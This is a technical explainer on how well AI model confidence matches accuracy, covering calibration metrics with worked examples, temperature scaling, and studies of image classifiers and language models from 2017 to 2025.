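# Calibration of AI model confidence, from the 2021 safety problem list to reasoning models and agents

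## What calibration means, how it is measured and what was asked for in 2021

A weather model that gives a "70% chance of rain" is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days that get this forecast. Likewise, 70% of the answers that an AI model gives with 70% confidence should be right. Confidence here means the probability that a model attaches to its answer being correct, whatever method produces that probability. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often its answers are correct. Forecasters had the idea long before machine learning researchers took it up. Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, and researchers still apply his score to neural networks.

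Calibration is a property of a group of forecasts, so a single forecast cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. If the day stays dry after a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, the forecast may still have been good, since three in ten such days should stay dry. Measuring calibration therefore requires many answers that someone has checked for correctness.

Calibration is also separate from accuracy. A model that gets 30% of a hard exam right can be calibrated if its confidence is equally low, and a model that gets 90% right is overconfident if it gives every answer 99% confidence. Overconfidence equals average confidence minus accuracy when the difference is positive.

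### The 2021 problem list

Calibration entered the AI safety agenda in its present form with *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). This research roadmap divides the open problems of machine learning safety into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the use of machine learning to reduce wider risks such as cyberattacks. It lists calibration under monitoring, along with detecting unusual inputs and searching for hidden behaviour in models.

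Hendrycks and colleagues start their argument with the monitor, the person (or, in later systems, the automatic rule) that decides whether to accept, check or override a model's output. Monitors who can tell when to trust a system will stop many failures before they do harm, but those who can't may defer to it too much and give it more control than they should. A model can help by showing the limits of its "domain of competence", the set of inputs it handles well. The natural way to do this is to give lower confidence on inputs outside that set. Hendrycks and colleagues judged that the models of the time did this badly and were often overconfident.

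They then named directions for research, which come to four requests:

1. Better calibration on typical test data, that is, data like the data used in training.
2. Calibration on test data unlike the training data, a situation called distribution shift. They considered this the greater challenge.
3. Uncertainty expressed in language. Their example is a forecast with a contingency: event A has a 60% probability if event B occurs and 25% if it does not.
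4. Calibrated confidence for free-form answers, meaning sentences and paragraphs that a model generates, as opposed to a label it picks from a list.

A single probability does not satisfy the contingency in request 3. A 40% probability for event A is consistent with the 60/25 split if B has a probability of three in seven, but someone given only the 40% would not know to revise it to 60% on learning that B has happened.

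The passage specifies no target figure or metric for any of the four requests. This hardly mattered for requests 1 and 2, because the field already had standard, though flawed, measures. But how to measure calibration in free-form answers was still an open problem.

### Four measures and one worked example

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition most later work uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

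$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

This definition covers only the answer the model picks. A stricter version for classifiers requires the probabilities of all the classes to be jointly calibrated, including those the model did not choose. The weaker version is the one that matters to a monitor who has a single answer to judge.

No finite test can check the definition directly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and most exact values turn up once or never. The usual way out is to group answers with similar confidence into bins. Write $B_m$ for the answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ for the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ for their average confidence, with $n$ answers in all. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of each bin:

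$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

RMS calibration error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and then takes the square root, so a large gap in one bin counts more than the same total error spread across many bins. Later benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, report this figure.

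$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

The Brier score needs no bins. With $p_i$ the confidence of answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Papers on classifiers often use a version that compares the probabilities of all the classes with the true label, and its values are not comparable with the values here. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, which is why later researchers used it as a training reward. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and the example below shows the problem this causes.

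The last of the four measures concerns discrimination, how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Take every possible pair of one correct answer $i$ and one wrong answer $j$. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a name from the early study of signal detection) is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting one half:

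$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}\,n_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\Bigr)$$

A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a model that gave 51% confidence to every correct answer and 50% to every wrong one would score 1, even though its confidences would be nearly useless as probabilities.

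Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of them and gets 45 of those right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 40 and gets 24 of those right. In total, it gets 69 right and 31 wrong.

The 90% group is right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.15. The 60% group is right 60% of the time, a gap of zero. ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, which some papers would print as 9%. RMS calibration error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.15², about 0.116. For the Brier score, each answer at 90% adds 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and each answer at 60% adds 0.16 if right and 0.36 if wrong. The total over 100 answers is 22.2, so the Brier score is 0.222.

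AUROC compares each correct answer with each incorrect one, which gives 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs, and the two tie in 1,059. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58, a little better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

A model that gives the same 100 answers with 69% confidence in each has an ECE of exactly 0, because its average confidence equals its accuracy and all the answers fall in one bin. Its Brier score, 0.214, is also better than the original model's. But its confidence gives no information about which answers are wrong. The third row of the table shows the original model with its 90% confidence corrected to 75% and its 60% left unchanged.

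| Forecast | ECE | RMS calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0.09 | 0.116 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 69% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 75% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, yet it ranks the uninformative forecast above the original one because the original model loses more by its overconfidence than it gains by separating answers into groups with different success rates. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) uses a decomposition in its comparisons that shows this, in which the Brier score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right, and here it is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139. Resolution, the gain from separating the answers, is 0.0054 for the original model. Reliability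 is the squared calibration error, 0.0135. The correction removes the reliability term and keeps the resolution, which gives a score of 0.2085.

Suppose the monitor can check 40 of the 100 answers. With the original model or the corrected one, it checks the 60% group and finds 16 of the 31 errors. If the model instead gives 69% confidence to every answer, the monitor can only pick at random and should expect to find about 12. Choosing which answers to check requires discrimination, which a model can lack even when its calibration error is zero. A report that gives ECE without AUROC or a similar measure therefore omits the more practical half of the assessment.

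Calibration still matters for what the monitor does next. At 90% confidence, the 60 unchecked answers should contain 6 errors, but they contain 15. Someone who relies on the 90% figure to decide that these answers are good enough to ship makes a mistake that the corrected forecast would have prevented.

The gain in this example is small, with 16 errors found instead of 12, because an AUROC of 0.58 is poor. Recalibration of this kind will not raise the AUROC.

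### Reliability diagrams and temperature scaling

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, all its points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The example model has one point on the diagonal, at 60%, and one well below it, where confidence is 90% and accuracy is 75%. The diagram shows at which confidence levels a model is miscalibrated, which a single ECE figure cannot. It does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a handful of answers. Guo and colleagues therefore print a histogram of confidences above each diagram.

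Once the gap is known, somebody can try to close it without retraining the model. This is post-hoc recalibration: adjusting the confidence of a finished model with a small labelled set. The simplest method is temperature scaling. A classifier, or a language model choosing among fixed options, first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each option $k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before that step:

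$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

If $T$ is greater than 1, the probabilities move closer together and confidence falls. As $T$ grows without limit, the probability of each of the $K$ options approaches $1/K$. If $T$ is below 1, confidence rises. The order of the options for a given question never changes, so the model picks the same answers and its accuracy does not change. To choose $T$, one finds the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to the true answer, on the labelled set. This search over one number takes a fraction of a second.

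If each question in the worked example has two options, the best $T$ is just under 2. It changes the 90% to about 76% and the 60% to about 55%, which lowers ECE from 0.09 to about 0.02. Some error remains because $T$ changes the confidence of both groups, and only one needed correcting. Platt scaling has two parameters, one that multiplies the logit and one that is added to it, so it could match both 75% and 60% exactly.

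More flexible calibration methods can do worse than simple ones. Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with five alternatives on image and text classifiers. On a task with 100 classes, the most flexible alternative, which fits a full matrix of parameters, overfitted the small labelled set and raised ECE from 0.165 to 0.255. Temperature scaling lowered the same model's ECE to 0.013. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was mostly one-dimensional, a general excess of confidence.

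All of this assumes that the labelled set resembles the data the model will meet later. Guo and colleagues state the assumption plainly.

### Bins and sample size

ECE depends on how the analyst chooses the bins, and a different choice can reverse a conclusion. Bins that are too wide can hide errors, because overconfidence in one part of a bin cancels underconfidence in another. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and another 50 at 60% confidence, of which 35 are right. With a separate bin for each group, both gaps are 0.10, so ECE is 0.10. With all the answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so ECE is zero.

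When a bin holds too few answers, chance alone can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. If such a model gives ten answers at 70% confidence, the share that are correct will differ from 0.70 by about 0.11 on average. With a thousand answers, the average gap is about 0.012. An ECE of 0.10 on a few hundred questions in fifteen bins may therefore be largely noise.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that these opposite biases can change which models appear better calibrated. The noise from small bins is larger for models with middling accuracy than for very accurate ones, because a share near 50% varies more from sample to sample than a share near 100%. When they plotted ECE against classification error for one family of image classifiers, the more accurate models appeared either better or worse calibrated,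 depending on the number of bins.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) compared estimators of calibration error at different sample sizes and found that bins holding equal numbers of answers give less bias than bins of equal width. The best number of bins depended on the number of answers. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) found that tuning the temperature to minimise one version of the calibration error improves that version most, so the improvement is limited evidence of better calibration in general. The introductory *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) lists several variants that use flexible bins or replace the bins with smoothed density estimates. None of these variants has replaced plain ECE in everyday use.

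*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that binned ECE can reward a forecaster for hiding what it has learned. Suppose the true probabilities of $n$ events are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An honest forecaster reports each probability, so its reports spread over all $m$ bins, each bin holds few events, and chance alone produces an error of the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$. A lazy forecaster who always reports 50% puts every event in one bin and gets an error of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 events and 100 bins, the errors are, up to constants, 0.1 for the honest forecaster and 0.01 for the lazy one. As with the constant 69%, the less informative forecast scores better, but here the honest forecaster has made no mistake.

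They propose squaring the total gap in each bin instead of taking its absolute value, and normalising accordingly. The expected error then splits into a part that is zero for honest reports and a part that comes from chance and does not depend on the reports, so a forecaster cannot lower the expected error by misreporting. A measure that uses only the confidence of the top answer needs one further correction, because a forecaster could otherwise change which answer ranks first. In their test on one small image network, trained many times on different subsets of the data, the usual error reversed its trend between 5 and 2,000 bins and theirs did not. Two thousand bins is an extreme setting and one architecture is limited evidence, but the theoretical point does not depend on the experiment.

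A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in ECE between two papers means little unless they used the same bins on samples of similar size, but a fall from 0.165 to 0.013 is large enough to be meaningful. The Brier score has none of these binning problems and is worth checking alongside the ECE, though it mixes calibration with accuracy.

### Image classifiers up to 2021

The overconfidence that Hendrycks and colleagues referred to had been found in image classifiers. In 2005, neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-way classification tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern networks no longer did. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet, a far more accurate 2016 design, on a benchmark with 100 classes. LeNet's ECE was 0.049 and the ResNet's was 0.165. Across most of the datasets and networks they tested, ECE was between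 0.04 and 0.10.

They could not prove a cause, but ECE grew with the depth and width of the network and shrank with stronger regularisation, the penalties in training that keep a network's parameters small. They attributed this to the usual training objective, the negative log-likelihood. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower that objective further only by raising its confidence on images it already gets right, and that extra confidence is not justified on new images. In one training run, the error on test images kept falling, from 29% to 27%, while the log-likelihood on the same images got worse, meaning that the network's classifications improved while its probability estimates got worse.

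Temperature scaling corrected most of this miscalibration with little computation, on data like the labelled set. In that sense, a method that met request 1 for classifiers existed four years before anyone made the request.

Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on standard image sets and then tested them on distorted copies of the test images, using sixteen kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Accuracy fell as the distortion grew, and the networks did not lower their confidence enough to match. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the median expected calibration error (ECE) over all the distortions was 0.127 for the plain network and 0.049 after temperature scaling. In the quarter of cases with the largest errors, ECE was at least 0.288 for the plain network and at least 0.180 after temperature scaling.

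Temperature scaling still helped on distorted images, but much of its benefit was gone when it was needed most. On a third kind of data, ad-click records in which the researchers scrambled some of the features, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

The most robust method was the ensemble, which trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. Its median ECE on the distorted images was 0.037, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Using five networks takes five times the computation, which was practical for small classifiers but is less practical for a large language model.

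Minderer and colleagues later measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that the newest designs, among them the Vision Transformer (an image model built on the same architecture as language models), were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Their calibration also worsened more slowly under distribution shift, and it worsened less in larger models than in smaller ones. Neither size alone nor the amount of training data explained the improvement. For one mid-sized network, ECE after temperature scaling stayed at 0.0185 when the number of pretraining images increased three-hundredfold. They suspected the architecture was responsible but could not show why.

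In a question close to the monitor's, they also asked whether to use a more accurate model or a better calibrated one when the model can pass doubtful cases to a person at a fixed cost. In their comparison, the accurate model's classification error was 0.08 lower and the calibrated model's ECE was 0.009 lower. The accurate model cost less to run unless it passed on more than 70% of the cases. Other costs could give another result, but this one gives some reason to doubt that calibration should come first.

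Hendrycks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues for the general claim that models are often overconfident. The claim was thus already somewhat out of date by then for the best image classifiers, but not for language models.

### Language models and the stages of their training

How reliable a language model's confidence is depends on which stage of training the model has reached. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Some older models were pretrained to fill in missing tokens instead. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of a task paired with the outputs they want, such as questions with their correct answers.

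*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) examined BERT and RoBERTa, two models of about 110 million parameters, after fine-tuning on tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. On test data similar to the training data, ECE was between 0.018 and 0.027, and temperature scaling reduced it to about 0.01 or less. On harder data from another source, ECE ranged from 0.036 to 0.126. The clearest example is a task in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a sentence. RoBERTa got 82% right on the set similar to its training data, with an ECE of 0.018. On a harder set, built to exploit the weaknesses of such models, it got 42% right and ECE rose to 0.119. A temperature fitted on the first set lowered this only to 0.112.

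Label smoothing did help on the harder set. This change in training sets the target for the correct answer at 90% instead of 100% and spreads the rest over the wrong answers. It cut RoBERTa's ECE on the harder set to 0.021 but raised it on the familiar set to 0.088. The method makes a model less confident everywhere, without teaching it to distinguish data on which it does badly from data on which it does well, so it improves calibration on the first and worsens it on the second.

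These were still classifiers built on language models. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, studied calibration in models that produce the answer as text. They used T5, BART, GPT-2 and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets. To compute the confidence in a candidate answer, they multiplied the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens, then divided by the sum of these products over all the candidates.

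UnifiedQA was badly calibrated on a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with 44% accuracy and an ECE of 0.222. This ECE covers all the candidate answers, not just the chosen one, so it isn't exactly comparable with the figures above. Most of the model's confidences were close to 0 or 1. When asked which process has oxygen and sugar as its products, the uncorrected model put essentially all its probability on respiration, which is the wrong answer.

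Further fine-tuning to raise the right candidate's score above the others, followed by temperature scaling, reduced ECE on the exam to 0.075. Larger models were better calibrated even before this correction. On the researchers' other multiple-choice sets, UnifiedQA had an ECE of 0.095 with 3 billion parameters and 0.067 with 11 billion. Jiang and colleagues noted that Guo and colleagues had found the opposite in image classifiers. They suggested that a large language model, unlike a ResNet trained on a small image set, does not run out of training data.

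Jiang and colleagues met two problems with language that do not arise in image classification. The first is that a model assigns probability to a particular wording rather than to its meaning. In a question about a person who had practised for months before a driving test, the model gave the correct option, "devoted", a probability of 0.04 and gave "dedicated" 0.94. Summing the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option improved calibration on most of their datasets. The second problem is grading. They considered testing free-form answers but dropped the idea, because a correct answer can take many forms and they had no reliable way to mark them. Calibration can't be measured without knowing which answers are correct, so Request 4 had to wait for a way to grade them.

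The researchers computed these models' confidence from token probabilities, and none of the models expressed uncertainty in words. This line of work therefore offered little basis for request 3, uncertainty in language.

The language models in wide use today have gone through preference tuning as well as pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In preference tuning, people compare outputs, or a reward model trained on their comparisons scores them, and further training makes the preferred kind of output more likely. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). A reasoning model has also gone through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, calling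 tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, reading the results and choosing the next action. An agent's confidence is about whether the whole task will succeed, and it may already have acted by the time anyone can judge the outcome.

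## Why pretrained language models are often well calibrated

Base models are often well calibrated on exam and trivia questions, even though no step in pretraining aims at calibration. Pretraining scores a model only on its next-token predictions, using the log loss, which temperature scaling also minimises. The log loss explains much of this calibration.

### What the log loss rewards

Suppose that in the training text the phrase "the test came back" continues with "negative" 70% of the time and "positive" 30% of the time, and that nothing earlier in the text helps to tell the two cases apart. If the model gives "negative" a probability of $q$ and "positive" the rest, its expected loss is

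$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The derivative is zero where $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, so the loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, the true frequency.

| Probability given to "negative" | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.765 |
| 99% | 1.389 |

Nearly all the loss in the last row comes from the 30% of cases in which "positive" follows, each of which has a loss of 4.6. A score that only counted correct predictions would not improve if the model moved from 99% to 70%, because any $q$ above 50% makes "negative" the top prediction, which is right in 70% of cases.

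The log loss is thus a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but a model trained on it may still be miscalibrated, because no real model reaches the lowest possible loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the available model with the lowest log loss is miscalibrated. Two classes are equally common. Points of class 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and points of class 1 are spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1, a point is equally likely to belong to either class, and outside that range its class is certain. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these data. The curve passes through 50% at zero and rises from there, so points a little above zero get more than 50% confidence in class 1 but belong to it only half the time. Logistic regression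 could instead forecast 50% for every point, which would be perfectly calibrated, but that forecast has a higher log loss because it also gives 50% to the points whose class is certain.

Błasiok and colleagues use a weaker condition than reaching the overall minimum loss. It requires that no fixed rule for changing a finished predictor's outputs, such as replacing every 70% with 60%, lowers its expected loss. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when it meets this condition. If answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, no other single number gives a lower log loss. If they are right 60% of the time, replacing 70% with 60% lowers the loss. A predictor can meet this condition and still be far from the best possible one.

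Logistic regression fails the test because it cannot apply a simple correction to its own output. A large neural network can, since a few extra layers are enough to compute one. If such a correction would have lowered the loss, continued training would probably have found it. Błasiok and colleagues present this argument as a heuristic, though they also prove a version of it for an idealised training method.

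The condition applies to loss on new data. The overconfident image classifiers of 2017 met it only on their training images. Language models train on so much text that their loss is nearly the same on new text as on training text.

### Multiple-choice questions in 2022

The best-known early evidence is Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The tests were every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative test suite; MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects; and three other sets. The prompt listed the options with letters, as in "(A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington", and the model's confidence in an option was the probability it gave to that letter.

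When the prompt lists the options, the model can answer with a single token, so paraphrases of the same answer don't compete for probability, as they had in Jiang and colleagues' work two years earlier. Kadavath and colleagues found worse calibration in BIG-Bench's default format, which requires the model to write out the whole answer.

With lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated without any later adjustment. ECE almost always fell as models grew, and it fell further when the prompt included five solved examples. Accuracy and calibration showed no noticeable correlation across the BIG-Bench tasks, and the large models were calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that was difficult for them.

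Kadavath and colleagues then replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it twenty solved examples did not help. Some questions no longer have a single correct answer after this change, but the great majority of MMLU questions still make sense.

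Their explanation is that ordinary multiple choice only requires a model to compare several concrete options. With "none of the above", it must judge each option by itself. This is closer to what monitoring requires, because a model's output in ordinary use may be wrong with no better alternative to compare it with.

Calibration was better on a true/false test. The researchers paired each question with either its correct answer or a randomly chosen wrong one and asked whether the answer was true. The largest model was well calibrated except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident. So the failure with "none of the above" does not mean that base models cannot judge a single answer. But people had written the wrong answers in this test, and models were worse at judging answers they had generated themselves.

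The study covered one company's models at four sizes. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) later tested the effect of size on Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text in the same order. Size made little difference to calibration at next-token prediction, where every model had an ECE below 0.1. It made more difference when the next token began a name or other fact in a Wikipedia text.

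On MMLU, ECE fell steadily with size even though none of the Pythia models did much better than random guessing. The larger models answered hardly more questions correctly, but their confidences were lower and closer together, as they should be when a model is guessing. The trend mostly held in several other model families, with exceptions among the LLaMA models.

### Grouping answers by meaning

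The fourth request from 2021 was for calibrated confidence in free-form answers. Lettered options avoid the hard part of this request. When a model writes its own answers, paraphrases such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" again split the probability between them.

A group at Apple gave an account of when base models are calibrated on such answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a grouping function sorts every possible answer to a question into classes with the same meaning. The probability of a class $k$ is the sum over the answers $z$ in it,

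$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{class } k} p(z \mid \text{question})$$

and the model's confidence $c$ is the probability of its largest class. The model counts as right if that class contains the reference answer. Calibration then has its usual meaning, with $c$ as the confidence.

Researchers can't add up the probabilities of all possible strings, so they generate many answers, group them and use the share in the largest group. This gives a sampling-based confidence, which the model itself never states.

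### A miscalibrated model leaves loss on the table

Suppose a model gives its largest class of answers 70% probability on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every answer in that class until the class totals 60%, and raising all the others in proportion, would cut the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673, counting only the choice between the largest class and the rest. The loss on a whole answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, which pretraining minimises, so this change would reduce the pretraining loss.

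Nakkiran and colleagues make this precise. Their reweighting multiplies the probability of each answer in the largest class by $e^{\tau(c)}$, where $\tau$ is any function of the confidence $c$ with values from −1 to 1, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Lowering the confidence from 70% to 60% takes a factor of about 0.64. Their Theorem 7 states that a model is perfectly calibrated on the grouped answers if and only if no such reweighting lowers its expected loss. The theorem holds for any model, any way of grouping the answers and any set of questions.

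The proof rests on a short calculation. Let $a$ be 1 if the largest class is right and 0 otherwise. When the reweighting is switched on very slightly, the expected loss changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c-a)\bigr]$$

If accuracy equals confidence at every level, this slope is zero for every $\tau$, and because the loss is convex in the change, no such change lowers it. If accuracy falls short of confidence at some level, making $\tau$ slightly negative there lowers the loss.

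A version of the argument also covers models that are only nearly calibrated. This version matters because the reduction in loss from correcting a calibration error shrinks quickly as the error gets smaller. It falls from about 0.023 for a gap of ten percentage points to 0.006 for a gap of five. Removing small errors therefore lowers the pretraining loss very little, so the argument supports expecting approximate calibration at most.

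### Predicting the answer before writing it

The theorem shows that a miscalibrated model's loss can be reduced, but not that training will find the reduction. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore assume that pretraining finds any reduction that is easy for the model to learn.

Whether a reweighting is easy to learn is a real question, because a language model writes one token at a time. To make an answer that means "Paris" less likely, it has to shift its probabilities from the first token on. It therefore needs, at each point, the probability $g$ that the answer begun so far will end up in the largest class. Their Theorem 10 shows that once these values are available, the correction is simple. The probability of each candidate token is multiplied by

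$$1 + \bigl(e^{\tau(c)}-1\bigr)\,g$$

and the results are rescaled.

Suppose the first token is "Paris" with probability 0.3, "The" with 0.5 and "Rome" with 0.2. Answers that start with "Paris" always mean Paris, those that start with "The" mean Paris 80% of the time, and those that start with "Rome" never do. Confidence in Paris is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. To lower it to 0.6, we multiply the three probabilities by 0.64, 0.71 and 1, then rescale them to about 0.26, 0.48 and 0.27. Applying the same rule to the later tokens brings the total for Paris to exactly 0.6.

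The theory's central condition is therefore that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, before it writes anything. It does not have to know the correct answer. For example, a model that never learned who won a minor chess tournament may still be able to predict that its answers will be spread over a dozen names, and the calibrated result is then a low probability for each name. The condition is plausible for short factual questions but much less so for problems that take several steps to solve, so the theory does not guarantee calibration for answers written after a chain of thought.

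| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration on grouped answers is equivalent to having no useful reweighting left | Proved (Theorem 7) |
| If the model can predict which class its answer will fall into, the reweighting is simple to compute | Proved (Theorem 10) |
| A reweighting that is simple to compute is also easy to learn | Conjectured |
| Pretraining uses up every reduction in loss that is easy to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |

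The chain depends mostly on the last two rows, and Nakkiran and colleagues say that the whole chain is a conjecture. It is useful because it makes predictions that experiments can test.

### The test on base models

The study includes more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The four question sets were GSM8K (school word problems in mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen because OpenAI's earlier models got them wrong). The evaluations cover both base and tuned models, answering directly or with a chain of thought. Among these cases, the theory predicts calibration only for base models that answer directly, whether in a word or phrase or in a full sentence.

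Each prompt contained five solved examples. For each question, the researchers generated 50 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. For mathematics, they usually compared the final answers as text. For the rest, another language model extracted the essential part of each answer and judged which answers meant the same thing. They measured smooth calibration error on up to 10,000 questions per set. This measure is related to ECE but averages over neighbouring confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins.

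Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated on all four sets. Calibration differed little between phrase and sentence answers, even though the prompts for sentences deliberately varied the wording. This is good evidence that the calibration applies to the meaning of the answers, since the extra variety would have worsened a score based on exact strings.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of confidence. If the true share of the largest class is 70%, the observed share will typically be off by six or seven points. This noise makes a calibrated model look somewhat worse than it is, so it cannot explain the good result.

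To test the central condition more directly, the researchers attached a small trainable add-on to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained it to predict the spread of the model's answers to a GSM8K problem from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted the spread well, the underlying model was well calibrated. This check doesn't need correct answers, so in principle it could predict calibration on questions that have no answer key. But the evidence covers only fifteen combinations of model and answer style, from one model family and one question set. All but one of the badly predicted combinations used a chain of thought, so much of the pattern may reflect the difference between direct answers and long ones.

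### Why size mattered in 2022 and not in 2025

On this measure, base models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as models with tens of billions. Nakkiran and colleagues also found no correlation between calibration error and accuracy, which they used as a stand-in for scale because developers often do not publish training details. By contrast, Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated, and Zhu and colleagues had found the same on most tasks.

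The studies measured confidence differently. In 2022 it was the probability of one letter among a few printed options, and in 2025 it was the share of 50 freely written answers that agreed. A small model that doesn't know the answer to an open question tends to write many different answers, so its confidence is low without any special skill. With lettered options, it has to spread its probability evenly over A, B, C and D to show low confidence, and Pythia's MMLU scores suggest that small models are poor at this even when they are only guessing.

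The difficulty for the theory remains, because multiple choice is a special case of grouping, with one class per letter, so Theorem 7 applies to it. If small models are miscalibrated on multiple choice, their loss could still be reduced. The most likely reason for the miscalibration is that exam questions with lettered options make up a small part of the pretraining text. A small model therefore reduces its loss only a little by getting their probabilities right, while a larger model has spare capacity for this. Neither study tested this explanation. The models also came from different generations, so the 2022 size trend may have weakened for reasons unrelated to the measure.

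### Where the result stops

All four question sets have short answers that can be checked against a key. A grouping function is easy to define when the answer is a name or a number. It is not clear what the classes would be for a page of advice that makes twenty claims, some right and some wrong, and Nakkiran and colleagues did not test answers like that.

The theory also assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training text. No model is pretrained only on trivia, so they suppose that training on a large and varied body of text makes a model behave as if it had trained on each set of test questions. They would expect this to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Minimizing log loss fits a model's probabilities to the text, so if 70% of the passages on some subject repeat a myth, the lowest loss comes from giving the myth 70%. On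 trivia, the text and the answer key mostly agree, so a model calibrated to the text also looks calibrated to the answers. Kadavath and colleagues similarly warned that their analysis does not separate the truth from what people say. But their large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the options were printed in the prompt, so any failure may be limited to free answers.

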